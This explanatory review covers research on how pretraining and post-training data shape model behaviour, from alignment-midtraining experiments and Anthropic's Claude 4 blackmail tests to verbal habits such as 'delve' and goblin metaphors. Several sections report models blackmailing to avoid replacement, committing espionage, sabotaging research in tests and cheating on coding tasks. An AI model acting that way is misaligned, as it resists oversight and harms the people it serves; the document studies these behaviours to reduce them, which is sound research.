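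The effect mostly disappeared in seven chat tests, which included a check on whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules and a set of ChatGPT conversations likely to bring out deception. The positive and negative copies scored about the same on five of them. On the other two, the positive copy did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the negative copy did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

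The last group of tests gave the models tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The copy trained with positive documents did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The copy that skipped the documents never did better than the other two on the chat tests, and it did clearly worse on two of the tests. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw the model's attention to alignment, which could help it learn good behaviour from later rewards. This would fit the odd result for the 6.9-billion-parameter model that trained on misaligned documents throughout. It fits less well with the versions of that model that received the documents late, like OpenAI's, because they stayed worse than the unfiltered model.

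For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers had an AI read post-training datasets and predict which examples would make a model misaligned. Removing those examples usually improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether doing so helped in open-ended conversation.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments used documents from the same project but differed in almost everything else.

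| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | about the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late | about 340 million tokens, late |
| Post-training | conversations and preferences, with some safety examples | reasoning examples and rewards, no safety training |
| How the model answered | chose an option directly | reasoned in writing first |
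| Tests | multiple-choice questions | the same questions, chats and longer tasks |

Where both teams used the same questions, they found an effect in the same direction. They disagree mainly about whether the effect extends to other kinds of behaviour, which Tice and colleagues did not test because their models were too small for long tasks. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the choice of tests. A model could learn from thousands of documents about similar dilemmas which option an AI picks, without becoming more honest with its users.

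The amount of synthetic text is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI used about two-thirds as much as went into the late versions of the smaller model, which showed the largest effects. But OpenAI's model had probably trained on far more ordinary text beforehand, so the same documents may have had less effect on it.

Post-training is a more promising candidate. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined it directly using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one copy of a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens describing clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and a second copy on descriptions of clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples could not show which motive was right.

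When the two motives later called for different crews, the charter model chose the fair crew 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the models interpreted the ambiguous examples. After the team replaced just 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model chose the fair crew 13% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

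Replacing the examples with rewards also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the share of fair choices by 34 percentage points after training on ambiguous examples, but by 8 after training with rewards on the same kind of task. OpenAI's models had extensive training with rewards and the 6.9-billion-parameter models had none, which could explain much of the difference in their results. But the evidence comes from one simple invented task, usually with one training run per condition. A story about an AI that lies to its makers may also affect a model differently than a rulebook for shipping clerks would.

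Writing out their reasoning before answering could also have reduced the effect, because it lets models consider what the developer would want, or notice that the situation looks like a test, instead of relying on their first association. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may have made its models better at recognising tests, but it did not measure this.

Members of both teams later worked together on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They trained a base model on documents about AIs that behave badly in one setting, identified by an invented word, and normally everywhere else. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice in that setting and tested it in other settings.

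The 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. Other kinds of misaligned behaviour fell from 41% to 17%. Writing about AI can therefore affect more than multiple-choice answers. But the result did not hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, so the size of OpenAI's model alone is a poor explanation for its results. Instructing the model to give harmful advice during the harmful training worked better than training on the documents.

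### Blackmail by Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces. According to Fortune (2025), the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not otherwise reach their goals. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic built the scenarios to force a choice, so the results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

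Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give Anthropic's account of the cause. They considered three hypotheses about the Claude 4 models:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Claude picked it up from other training, such as rewards for solving tasks.
- Safety training did not cover this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

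They now think the last explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, while the blackmail tests had the model act on its own with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues argue that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in line with its training text. If rewards had been teaching the behaviour, more training with rewards should have made it worse. In their experiments, further training in environments that target harmlessness reduced it, even in a model that had received no new documents. This is evidence against harmlessness training as the cause, but weaker evidence about rewards for solving tasks, which the experiment did not include.

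Researchers changed the AI's name in a test in which it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This suggests that part of the safety training had become attached to the character called Claude. The test doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from. It might have come from science fiction, news reports, or thrillers about human blackmailers.

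### Stories about better machines

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change a base model's predictions about how AIs behave. They had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They then trained the base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model trained without the stories, though none of the stories were about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

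A larger set of documents that combined stories with texts discussing the constitution directly worked better, lowering the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories describe an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

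Tice and colleagues tried training 6.9-billion-parameter models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, but these worked far less well than documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and that small models may be unable to apply lessons from a story about a river journey to questions about shutdown. Anthropic's models were larger, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did.

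Anthropic also found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived training with rewards, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. But Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Together with the trading experiment, this suggests that documents have a lasting effect mainly when later training reinforces the same behaviour. No one has yet compared the two kinds of reward using the same model and documents.

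According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. A low score is weak evidence that a model behaves better in general if it trained on scenarios similar to the test, as Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios.

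### Did the old stories cause the blackmail?

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a public claim that the source was mainly "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post more cautiously describes science fiction as the most likely source.

Neither statement follows from the experiments, because new stories can improve a model's behaviour whatever made it bad. In another Anthropic experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Claude's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This improvement isn't evidence that Claude had learned to blackmail people from conversations containing bad advice.

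Anthropic favours the hypothesis that the safety training left a gap and that stories about evil AIs filled it. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second. The advice conversations are better evidence for a gap, and so is the finding that the model improved faster on the tests when tools were added to the chat exercises, even tools that were useless for the task.

To test the claim about stories, researchers would need to count them in Claude's training text, trace the blackmail to them, or remove them and train again. The post reports none of these. Anthropic has the corpus, but training a large model from scratch for one experiment would be extremely expensive.

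Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, investigated where chatbots get their statements about their own consciousness. She searched the pretraining and post-training text of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and followed the models through 66 pretraining checkpoints and three stages of post-training. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used in post-training. Training on those conversations made the models speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed claims to be conscious.

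The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a set phrase is much easier to count than a plot in which a machine turns on its makers. But the result is a reason not to assume that what a chatbot writes about itself comes from novels or the web.

Tracing has produced one suggestive example, from a single conversation. When a large model objected to being shut down, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passage in its training text was the scene with the computer Hal.

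The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model comes closest to testing the effect of removing writing about AI from the training data. After post-training, its advantage was only 4 to 6 points on a test with two fixed answers. If existing writing about AI has a similar effect on larger models, it is probably one modest cause of misbehaviour among several. The small models were never tested on actions such as blackmail, so the effect on those could be larger or smaller.

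### Removing the text or adding to it

If writing about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous, the obvious remedy is to filter it out of the training data. The main objection is that the model would then know little about AI risk. It would be less useful for AI safety research, and it might give poor advice to governments or members of the public who asked about the dangers.

Ignorance could also make the model itself behave worse. Rewards are imperfect, so a model in training will sometimes succeed by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. What it learns from that success may depend on what it already associates with cheating.

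*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character removed the wider misbehaviour. If a model's corpus contained nothing on the subject, developers could not predict what the model would conclude about it.

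Tice and colleagues largely accept the objection and don't recommend removing all writing about AI. They filtered it to find out whether it had an effect, and they regard their blocklist as too crude for a commercial model. Adding positive documents worked much better than filtering, and after post-training it worked about as well on unfiltered text (13% misaligned choices) as on filtered text (16%). The positive documents also discuss the risks, since the AI in them often considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. The team still sees a case for removing some narrow material, such as technical details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

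This reply answers the worry about ignorance only if the positive documents work outside multiple-choice tests, and OpenAI's experiment did not find that they do. The reply also leaves people free to write about AI risk. Turner's proposed remedies likewise apply to how companies train models, and a developer can add a billion tokens of synthetic text far more easily than anyone could change what the public writes.

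## Verbal habits that post-training adds or strengthens

Many readers recognise chatbot writing by words such as "delve" and constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y". A program can count these without interpreting them, so researchers can trace them through training more precisely than they can trace a tendency to deceive. Post-training is an obvious possible source, because it also changes the balance of men and women in a model's stories. One company searched its own training records for the source of a verbal habit and published the results.

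### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to use small monsters such as goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

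The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality wrote 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in other responses. An internet fashion would have spread more evenly, as OpenAI points out. But a request for playful language could produce goblins by itself, so the figure doesn't show that training was responsible.

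OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the model had written during training with rewards. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison was within the same task, differences between tasks can't explain this result. But the answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness rather than the words themselves. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the word affected the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

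The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. As a hypothetical example, they might rise from 100 to 500 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 2 to 10 without it. The second rate is low, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's responses. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a reward for one style can easily affect another.

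OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as example conversations for later training. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of training teaches the model to mention goblins more often, and it then produces more examples with goblins. A search of the example conversations for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

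OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's standing instructions not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

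The investigation is unusually thorough because OpenAI had access to the rewards, the training examples and the users' traffic. Even so, it doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures. One guess is that the scoring system learned from ordinary text to associate nerds with fantasy games. OpenAI also didn't train one model without the reward and another without the contaminated examples, so it can't tell how much each contributed to the habit.

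### Measuring excess words

Outside researchers don't have such records, so they first have to establish which words models overuse. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict what the share would have been in 2024 without ChatGPT, and compared it with the actual share in two ways:

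gap = actual share − expected share

ratio = actual share / expected share

The ratio of actual to expected use is good at finding rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For common words, the gap between actual and expected use is more helpful. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which is a small ratio for such a common word but implies that a model was used on at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

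Scientific vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to language models. The COVID pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, but almost all were content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, mostly verbs. Kobak and colleagues raised their estimate of the minimum share of abstracts written or edited with a model to 13.5% by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a chosen set.

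The true share was probably much higher, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed for open-access papers. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points understates the use of models, because a third of the abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so can't reveal anything. A better minimum is

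(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

With a large enough set of words, nearly every text edited by a model contains at least one of them, so the minimum estimate is close to the true share of edited texts. By this method, models had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by the end of 2025. These estimates depend on predicting human vocabulary three years ahead. They would be too high if people have picked up the words from chatbots, or too low if people have started to avoid them.

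### Where "delve" came from

These counts show that models overuse certain words but don't explain why. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tested several explanations for the overuse of 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". All had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason, and GPT-3.5 used them more than people did in abstracts for the same papers.

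Juzek and Ward first considered whether the overuse came from the pretraining text. The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model was probably not just matching its corpus, although these collections were only stand-ins for the real one. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that African workers passed it on when they rated ChatGPT's answers. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, but most of the samples had only about a million words, so a rare verb might hardly appear in them.

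Juzek and Ward next considered the model's design. Llama 2 comes in a base version and a chat version with the same architecture. They measured how predictable the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's versions of them were to each Llama model, with a lower score meaning more predictable text.

| Abstracts | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

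The two kinds of text were about equally predictable to the base version, while GPT-3.5's text was clearly more predictable to the chat version. This suggests that the difference comes from post-training rather than architecture. But the scores cover whole abstracts, so features other than the 21 words could explain the difference.

That left human ratings as a strong candidate, but a first experiment was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to distrust abstracts that began with "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each version was given the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had to write the rest. The table shows some of the words the chat version used more.

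| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Chat version, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did. The exact ratios for rare words are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million is about one use in all of the base version's output.

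Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer these words. To imitate the raters AI companies often hire, they recruited 400 participants from countries where English is widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts of similar length on the same topic, one with many of the listed words and one with few. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

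A preference this slight can still produce a strong habit. In the standard theory of preference training, the odds of the preferred kind of answer rise by a factor of

e^(d/β), where d = ln(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.096

The setting β limits how far the model may move from its starting point. At a common value of 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Four rounds, each starting from the result of the last, would multiply them by about 47. This idealised calculation shows that ratings could produce the habit, but it doesn't show that they did so in Llama.

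The experiment has two weaknesses. A model wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so they may have differed in more than the listed words. Llama's chat version had also trained on example conversations, not only on preferences. Juzek and Ward discount the examples as a cause, but later studies suggest they matter.

### Repeated grammatical patterns

Habits can also be grammatical. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive", from a film review, and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", from a news summary, share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

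In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) used a program to label each word with one of 36 grammatical tags and list the most frequent sequences of four to eight tags. They call a sequence a template if it occurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. When eight kinds of post-trained model summarised film reviews, about 95% of their summaries on average contained a six-tag template, compared with about 38% of human texts, averaged over the reviews and human-written summaries of them. The difference depends on the genre. In summaries of medical evidence, which follow a fixed format, 83% of human texts contained a template, compared with 74% of OLMo's.

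Shaib and colleagues tagged 10 billion tokens of Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, to find where the model's templates came from. The 50,000 most common sequences of six tags included 75% of OLMo's templates. OLMo had learned to predict text that fits the templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training.

The list included only 34% of a random set of sequences that were not templates. The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as the share for human-authored text. Which description is correct affects the conclusion, because templates are common sequences by definition, and we would expect them to match a list of common sequences more often than random ones do. A fairer comparison would be with the templates that people use in their own summaries, which might match just as often.

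Most of OLMo's repeated sentence patterns were already frequent in its pretraining text, which is still evidence that style doesn't come only from post-training. But finding a pattern, or a word like "delve", in the corpus doesn't explain why a model uses it so often. Post-training could make a few of the patterns learned in pretraining far more common. Testing this requires comparing how often patterns appear, not just checking whether they appear in the corpus.

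### Comparing rates at every stage

A researcher studying a single phrase would measure how often it appears in the corpus, in the base model's output, in the text used at each stage of post-training, and in the model's output after each stage. The table gives invented rates for "it's worth noting", in uses per million words.

| Stage | Training text | Model's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 | 13 |
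| Example conversations | 38 | 40 |
| Preference training | 46 in preferred answers, 41 in rejected ones | 180 |
| Rewards | none | 170 |

In this example, the base model uses the phrase as often as its corpus does, and the next version uses it as often as its example conversations do. Preference training then raises the rate far above that of any text the model has seen, although the preferred answers contain the phrase only slightly more often than the rejected ones. Comparing only the corpus with the finished chatbot would show a fourteenfold rise but not the two different processes behind it.

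The corpus rate should come from text of the same kind as the output, because a count over the whole web includes shopping pages and forum posts. The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same, and the samples must be large. At 12 uses per million words, the count in a million-word sample would typically vary by chance between 8 and 16, so the researcher needs about 10 million words to estimate the rate to within 10%.

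*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for "wait", which models often write before they reconsider a step in a calculation. Some developers had reported that the word became more common during training with rewards, and took this as a sign that the model was learning to check itself. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate per 1,000 tokens was 0.04 after pretraining, 4.03 after midtraining (whose data included examples of step-by-step reasoning), and 4.94 in the finished base model. Training the base model directly with rewards raised the rate to about 12.7, but the usual route, with example conversations and preferences before the rewards, left it at about 4.5.

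Training with rewards rarely led models to start using the word "wait". Of 18 models whose base versions lacked the word, only one began to use it regularly, although the training raised scores on a set of mathematics problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Training with rewards could also remove the word. Kou and colleagues used 512 examples to teach a small model to write "wait". After 400 steps of training with rewards, the model never used the word in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%.

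Unlike an invented claim of checking, the use of "wait" depended partly on whether something was wrong. When Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in a solution, the Olmo 3 model trained directly with rewards soon wrote "wait" 74% of the time, compared with 25% when the solution was correct. The base model's figures were 47% and 20%. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics. The comparison between stages is a correlation, since nobody removed the reasoning examples and trained Olmo 3 again.

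The construction "not X, but Y" seems to develop differently. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied it in Mandarin and found that five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Very few of the 307 uses they examined were wrong, but 53% were unnecessary, for example because nobody had suggested the idea being rejected.

Peng and colleagues also followed five families of open models through post-training. The construction became more common in all five after training on example conversations, and again after preference training in the two families with a version from that stage. In the preference training data, the preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely to contain it than the rejected ones. Three of five reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same sentence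 rearranged as "Y, not X". OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't include a test of this kind.

However, 10 of the 12 open models still used the construction at most about half as often as people did. Their post-training mostly moved them towards the human rate, so it can't fully explain why commercial models use the construction so much more than people do. The human rate is uncertain because it is based on 38 uses.

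Other evidence points to more than one stage of training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds that the features that lead detection programs to classify text as AI-written are generally strongest after training on example conversations, though later stages add to them in news articles and some other genres. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models acquire the tendency to use em dashes in pretraining and that post-training determines how strong it is. When told to avoid em dashes, GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 wrote 5.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote none. These differences are weaker evidence than a comparison of stages within one model, because companies also use different corpora and the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

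### Model-written text in new corpora

A habit that begins in post-training can enter the next model's pretraining text, because people publish what chatbots write. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this text is in Common Crawl. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the programs' errors, using pages from before 2022 to help measure false alarms. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

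A simple calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose people use a phrase 10 times per million words and chatbots use it 100 times. If chatbots wrote 24% of a corpus, the phrase would occur

0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 100 = 31.6

times per million words. A new base model would then start with three times the human rate, and post-training could multiply it again. The real effect should be smaller, because many of the pages in the 24% also contain human writing. A model can also learn that the phrase belongs to a certain kind of page and rarely use it elsewhere.

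Filtering could reduce or increase the effect. The share was 27.5% on the websites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer who favours well-known sites would collect less model-written text. A quality classifier that scores polished prose highly might let in more of it. Visokay and colleagues expect older models to shape the style of newer ones, but they didn't train any models to test this. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on web pages from 2021 and another on pages from 2026, then compare the two before any post-training.

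Developers also deliberately add model-written text to pretraining data, and the evidence that models inherit habits from this text is stronger. Kou and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models they tested almost never wrote "wait", but all four Qwen3.5 base models wrote it about 1 to 2 times per 1,000 tokens. The base version of MiMo, whose pretraining text included reasoning examples, wrote it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens. A researcher who studied only the post-training of such a model would miss where the habit came from.
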